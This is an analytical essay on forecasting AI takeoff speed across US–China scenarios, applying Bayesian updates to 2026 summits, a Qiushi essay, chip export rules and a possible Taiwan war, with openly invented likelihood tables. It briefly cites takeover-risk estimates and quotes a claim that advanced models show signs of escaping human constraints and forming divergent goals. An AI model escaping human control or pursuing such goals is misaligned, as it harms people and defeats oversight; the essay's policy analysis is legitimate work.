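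The result is sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. According to Hamamoto, estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt), compared with 70–81% under Plan A. At 55%, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by only 0.15 to 0.26 points. Christiano's view is close to Greenblatt's. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the risk of a takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If the invented probability of 27.5% for a fast takeoff in an open race were correct, that risk would mean a 14% chance of a takeover from this scenario alone.

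If takeoff is slow, people can do much of the work after it starts, when they know more about the AIs involved, but in a fast takeoff they can use only what they have already prepared. This is a reason to spend more at first on preparing for fast scenarios than their probability suggests. But takeoff may not come in 2027, as thezvi warns, so a government shouldn't use up all its money and political support preparing for that year.

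Some measures would help in several scenarios. Better protection for model weights would make theft harder in an open race, help preserve a one-sided lead and make it harder for a secret project to cheat on a treaty. A planner should add up the benefits of such a measure across all the scenarios before comparing it with one that helps in a single scenario.

The formula is least reliable for very unlikely scenarios with enormous stakes. Nobody can tell whether a particular political crisis has a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of happening, yet the choice changes the estimated value of preparing for it tenfold. If the assumed harm is large enough, the formula could justify almost any budget for almost any scenario. It is more sensible here to look for cheap precautions that also help in more likely futures.

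## Revising the weights when geopolitics changes

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each meeting gave forecasters a reason to ask whether an agreed slowdown had become more likely. The invented table in the previous section gave an open race 55%, an agreed slowdown 20%, disruption 10% and a one-sided lead 15%, which made the overall chance of a fast takeoff 37.5%. Forecasters can use the same table to work out how much diplomatic news should change a forecast, and the change is usually smaller than one would expect from the headlines.

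### How far geopolitics can move the total

A forecast's sensitivity is how much it changes when an assumption about states' behaviour changes. For the table, the calculation is simple:

change in the chance of a fast takeoff = weight moved × (chance in the new row − chance in the old row)

A fast takeoff has a 50% chance in an open race and a 10% chance under an agreed slowdown. Moving 10 points of weight from the open race to the agreed slowdown lowers the overall chance of a fast takeoff by 4 points, to 33.5%. Moving them to disruption instead lowers it by 3 points, and moving them to a one-sided lead lowers it by only 1, because a country without a close rival can still go fast.

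The probability of "fast takeoff in an open race" is more sensitive to geopolitical change than the total probability of fast takeoff. Moving 10 percentage points from an open race to an agreed slowdown lowers the probability of that scenario by 5 points, but the total falls by only 4 because the probability of a fast takeoff despite the agreement rises by 1.

Geopolitical changes can also shift the forecast only within a limited range. Someone certain of a working agreement would still put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10%, and someone certain of an open race would put it at 50%. To get outside that range, they would have to change their mind about the technology. Raising the chance of a fast takeoff in an open race by 10 points adds 5.5 points to the overall chance, so a good new measurement of AI's research taste could easily change the forecast more than a summit would.

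### Updating on a joint statement

Forecasters have to infer from signals what states will do. Suppose Washington and Beijing issue a joint statement promising guardrails on AI. The forecaster estimates how likely such a statement would be under each kind of behaviour. This example uses invented likelihoods of 60% under an agreed slowdown, 10% under disruption, 30% with a one-sided lead and 30% in an open race, since racing governments also like to look responsible. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each weight by its likelihood, then scales the products so that they add up to 100%.

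| What states do | Weight before | Chance of the statement | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 55% | 30% | 16.5% | 49% |
| Agreed slowdown | 20% | 60% | 12% | 35% |
| Disruption | 10% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| One-sided lead | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | – | 34% | 100% |

The weight on an agreed slowdown rises by 15 points, but the chance of a fast takeoff falls only from 37.5% to 33.7%. About half of the added weight comes from the disruption and one-sided lead scenarios, where a fast takeoff was already less likely than in an open race.

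Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so 3%, 6%, 1% and 3% would give the same result. Writing the likelihoods down before the event helps, because afterwards almost anything a government does can seem to fit what the forecaster already believed.

If the statement doesn't come, the same method raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 39.5%. The statement has a 34% chance of coming, so the probability-weighted average of the two results is 0.34 × 33.7% + 0.66 × 39.5% = 37.5%, the same as the original forecast. The average equals the original forecast for any signal. The possibility that diplomacy will change a forecast is therefore no reason to lower it in advance, because the news could also raise it.

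A forecaster who had left slowdowns out altogether, as some at the AI Futures Project had before August 2026, should lower their overall forecast to correct that omission. They would need to make the same correction even if no summit were coming.

### Ranges, conditions and single storylines

When a probability is sensitive to what governments do, a forecaster should present it differently, for example by adding the range within which it could plausibly move. If the agreed slowdown became impossible and the open race took all its weight, the chance of a fast takeoff would rise from 37.5% to 45.5%. An equal shift in the other direction would lower it to 29.5%. A planner learns more from "37.5%, and probably between 30% and 46% after another year of diplomacy" than from 37.5% alone.

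Arrival dates should also be forecast separately for each geopolitical scenario. Suppose superintelligence arrives around 2028 in an open race and around 2040 under an agreement, and the two scenarios are equally likely. The average is 2034, but almost nobody should expect superintelligence in that year. Publishing both forecasts with the weight on each scenario avoids this problem and lets readers change the weights after a summit without redoing the takeoff model.

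A political surprise can rule out one scenario but barely change the probability of the class it belongs to. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a scenario in which Beijing merges its AI companies, steals an American model and provokes a crisis vote. This is one of many ways to get a fast takeoff in an open race, which together have a 27.5% chance. Now suppose Beijing credibly commits to keeping its companies separate, which can't happen in this scenario and is equally likely in every other future. The scenario's probability falls to zero, but the class's probability falls only to 26%, because the scenario was a small part of it.

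The weight on a class of scenarios should fall sharply when news removes something they all need, such as a supply of chips or two governments willing to let their companies race. After a surprise, it therefore helps to check how many other routes to the same outcome depended on what failed.

### The summits of 2026

At the Washington summit in September, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But as the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead "by at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

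Most published estimates put the lead at three to seven months. The president's belief about the lead matters more here than the true figure. A leader who thinks he is a year ahead can pause and still expect to stay ahead, but he may also see a proposal to pause as a trick by the side that is behind.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

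Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two countries had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls that precedent modest but a possible foundation for more.

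That precedent is a good reason not to read too much into the new promise. Companies in both countries kept building more capable AI after the 2024 agreement, so governments can evidently make such promises during something close to an open race. Keeping humans in command of weapons also does nothing to slow AI research.

Trump's changes of tone are another reason for caution. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that in September he was still calling AI safety concerns a hoax and suggesting that a "high IQ" president was the only guardrail needed. Words that can change this much in two months are weak evidence of what he will do in 2028. The November announcement is also weaker evidence than the joint statement in the example, because only one side made it. Likelihoods of 40%, 60%, 20% and 40% for the four rows seem more reasonable, and using them lowers the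 chance of a fast takeoff to 35.7%.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay online that went further than either leader. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

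The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Much of the rest is about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and slow international institutions. 青原 also attacks unnamed countries for imposing repeated rounds of export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. As jacquesthibs observes, the essay doesn't call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

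A follow-up eleven days later gives a better idea of what Beijing might agree to. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance") calls for red lines and for AI to always stay under human control. But it accepts that a comprehensive agreement is unlikely soon, and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It also defends each country's right to choose how it governs AI. A government that held to this would find it hard to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

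Such an essay would be fairly likely if China were racing, because the country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, whether or not it intends to slow down itself. Chinese companies don't sound as if they expect to stop. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have started to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence.

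The essay matters more as evidence about beliefs. In the two-state game from the section on racing, a government has a reason to hold back only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is high enough, and the essay makes it a little more likely that someone in Beijing thinks so. If the probability of such an essay appearing were 20% in an open race, 30% under an agreed slowdown, and 20% in the other two rows, the probability of a fast takeoff would fall to 35%.

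### Congress and chips

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to keep his promises. A formal treaty with Beijing would have required Democratic votes anyway, because it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A Democratic Congress may be more willing to regulate American companies, and KJZZ reports that voters of both parties had shown opposition to unlimited growth in data centres.

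A slowdown that Congress imposed without China doesn't fit any row of the table well. It would amount to an agreed slowdown if China matched it, but otherwise it might end the American lead. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously should add a row for it. Until then, the election should change the weights only slightly, with likelihoods of perhaps 70% under an agreed slowdown and 60% elsewhere, which gives 36.6%.

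Chip policy is better evidence because it costs money. Trump's Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad three days before he met Xi. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Other decisions suggest the opposite. Trump reportedly delayed tougher limits because he didn't want to insult China just before the visit. According to CNA, he also suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when newer chips will have surpassed them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips and Bessent is more hawkish, so some of these signals may only reflect whose view prevailed most recently.

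Even a costly action is weak evidence if several kinds of government would take it. Tighter chip controls fit an open race, and an attempt at a one-sided lead even better. They are also compatible with a slowdown, since Amodei and others want a longer lead so that America has room to slow down. With likelihoods of 50%, 30%, 50% and 60%, the rule raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 39.9%.

Unlike a speech, a chip rule also changes what countries can do. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. After Washington merely threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. If the new rule is as effective, weight should move from the open-race scenario to the one-sided-lead scenario, because China will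 be further behind whatever either government intends.

### The four signals together

| Signal | Open race | Agreed slowdown | Disruption | One-sided lead | Chance of fast takeoff after this signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump announces "joint guardrails" | 40% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 35.7% |
| *Qiushi* essay | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 35.0% |
| Democrats win Congress | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 36.6% |
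| Tighter rule on chips abroad | 50% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 39.9% |
| Each country's inspectors count the other's chips (hasn't happened) | 2% | 30% | 1% | 5% | 18.5% |

The likelihoods are judgements, and readers can replace them with their own. Together, the four real signals lower the chance of a fast takeoff from 37.5% to 35.5%. The chance of an agreed slowdown rises from 20% to 29%, and the chance of an open race falls to 50%. These changes are small for such an eventful month, partly because the chip rule cancels much of the effect of the talk.

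Inspections would shift the forecast about nine times as much as all of this combined. A government that intended to race would almost never let its rival's inspectors count its chips, because they would learn how strong it was and where to attack.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. The incident channel, the promise about military decisions and the guardrails all came from the same two leaders within two months, and after the first, the others were less surprising. Treating them as three independent signals, each with the likelihoods in the first row, would give 29.2%. The *Qiushi* essay may not be independent either, if the Party published it to prepare for the summit.

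Several events in the next few months should be more informative, and a forecaster could attach likelihoods to them now:

- Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A text on guardrails that both governments publish would count for more than another announcement by one of them, especially if it contained a number, such as a limit on training compute.
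- The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses, disruption becomes more likely, though a further extension wouldn't say much about AI.
- Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until about mid-February to get licences under the new chip rule. If Washington grants nearly all of them, the rule was mostly talk.
- Sooner or later an AI agent will cause a serious incident that crosses a border. Whether anyone uses the new channel, and how quickly, will show whether it exists outside a fact sheet.

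### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan belongs in the disruption row mainly because it would threaten the supply of AI chips. Taiwanese factories make and package most of the world's AI chips, and moving that work to the United States would take years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The war would hurt both the United States and China, because American companies rely on those factories and China relies on American chips.

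A war would stop companies from getting new chips but leave them the ones they already have, so the slowdown would grow over time. In ronbodkin's model, compute grows 2.8-fold a year. If the pace of progress is proportional to compute to the power of 0.4, as in the section on takeoff speed, then research would run at about 66% of the pace it would otherwise have reached after one year without new chips, and about 44% after two.

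The effect on takeoff therefore depends on when the war starts. A war two years before anyone has an AC could delay everything that follows. A war three months into a ten-month takeoff would probably come too late to stop the leading company, unless the fighting also reached its data centres. In a takeoff that lasts ten years, the loss of Taiwan's factories might determine who wins, since China has spent heavily on factories of its own.

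A higher risk of war changes the forecast much less than a war would. If tension around Taiwan shifts 5 points of weight from an open race to disruption, the chance of a fast takeoff falls by 1.5 points. If a war breaks out, disruption might get a weight of 80%, with the other scenarios sharing the remaining 20% in proportion to their old weights. The chance of a fast takeoff would then fall to about 24%. Governments that wait for the forecast to change before stockpiling chips or building factories elsewhere will act too late.

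### When AI progress changes what states do

Forecasts of AI progress also affect forecasts of how states will behave. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's bid for dominance to provoke sabotage, and Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost at once if America reaches superintelligence. RAND's 2025 paper on incentives argues that the approach of AGI will raise tension between the two countries and also give them reasons to cooperate, because neither could handle rogue actors or runaway AI agents alone.

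Expectations about AI can change how states behave even if those expectations are wrong. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy paper by David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, Frelinger says that expectations about the future already make countries behave unpredictably and misread each other. Mazarr also thinks relations could become more volatile as superintelligence begins to look attainable.

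Suppose a forecaster reads a new study and raises the chance of a fast takeoff in an open race from 50% to 70%. If nothing else in the table changes, the total rises by 11 points, to 48.5%. But if governments read the same study and are frightened enough by it that the forecaster moves 10 points from an open race to an agreed slowdown and 5 to disruption, the total comes to 40%. Most of the increase disappears, and a treaty and a conflict each become more likely.

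The same link makes diplomatic signals harder to interpret. Trump announced the guardrails two weeks after METR published its study of Anthropic, while he was under pressure over technology outages at home. If leaders talk about guardrails because AI is moving fast, their talk is evidence of both a slowdown and fast progress. In the joint-statement example, raising the chance of a fast takeoff in an open race from 50% to 58% would cancel the statement's whole effect. A forecaster who has already updated on METR's study shouldn't count that progress again, but one who can't see inside the companies might learn something from how worried governments look.

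### Planning without knowing which world it is

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman warn Washington against basing its whole strategy on one view of AI's future. Their eight possible worlds suit a plan with a base case, hedges against the other worlds, and signals that the base case is wrong. For example, a crash programme for superintelligence might make sense if catching up is hard and China is racing. If catching up is easy, a single national champion adds little security because rivals will soon copy whatever it builds, and the money would do more good protecting hospitals and power grids.

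The reason catching up is easy can matter as much as the fact that it is easy. If China develops a good alternative to American chips, Sullivan and Feldman expect export controls to become nearly useless. If it catches up by stealing or distilling models, controls can still buy time. A three-month reduction in China's lag would therefore call for different responses depending on whether it came from better Huawei chips or from distillation.

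They also list priorities that hold in most of the worlds, including computing power, energy, talent, manufacturing, risk management and allies. The list is sensible for a government that wants to stay ahead. But several items also speed up AI, so they are not safe choices for someone who thinks the race is the main danger. Acting on a base case can also make it more likely, as it would if an American crash programme provoked China to race.

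RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September 2026, takes the uncertainty further. In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen presents seven possible American strategies and argues that each depends on assumptions nobody can yet settle. Committing to one too early or too late would close off the others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the seven:

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
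|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress everyone else's |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China, with pooled compute |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, through voluntary commitments, testing and incident reports |
| Moratorium | Seek a verified worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent, or if necessary destroy, foreign programmes |
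| Continuity of Society | Build hardened, self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Let markets and competition produce safety as a by-product |

The choice between them depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether anyone can gain a decisive lead, and whether a government can suppress rival programmes. The last three largely distinguish the rows of the table. Until the answers are clearer, RAND wants the United States to fund measures that keep several strategies possible, such as better information on who has how much compute, technology to verify agreements, officials who understand AI, and emergency plans.

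Clark likes the approach but stresses that it would cost a lot. He thinks current American policy is mostly Acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

Cost is one difficulty, but some of the options also undermine each other. Deterrence requires the ability to destroy Chinese data centres, and building that ability would make Beijing less willing to join Co-Development. Secrecy that protects an American lead also makes it harder to convince China that America has stopped. A government can keep two conflicting options open for a while, but its rival will respond to the more threatening one.

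While Washington keeps its options open, US companies continue to race, and if a SAR arrives in 2027, some of those options will expire before the government chooses one. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, an earlier RAND paper (2026), similarly says that the wait-and-see approach to AI has failed to prepare society for shocks. Freedom of Action is not quite a wait-and-see approach, because it calls for spending now, but a government could easily claim to adopt it without spending the money.

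Other RAND researchers would narrow the options. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six strategies of their own and look for "no-regret" steps that make sense under any of them. Frelinger and Mueller would put resilience first.

This advice is more useful when a planner knows what weight would change a decision. Suppose equipment for inspecting data centres costs 1 unit and would be worth 10 if both governments wanted a deal. It is worth buying if the chance of such a deal is above 10%. November's diplomacy raised the weight on an agreed slowdown from 20% to 29%, but both figures are above that threshold, so the change should not affect the purchase. Because the equipment takes years to develop, it makes sense to start while a deal still looks unlikely.

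Stopping research is a much riskier decision. In the two-state game, a government that feared defeat as much as catastrophe had to be more than 71% confident that its rival would hold back, so a weight of 29% on an agreed slowdown is far too low. If each country's inspectors were counting the other's chips, the invented likelihoods would raise that weight from 20% to 75%, and a pause would start to look reasonable even to such a government.
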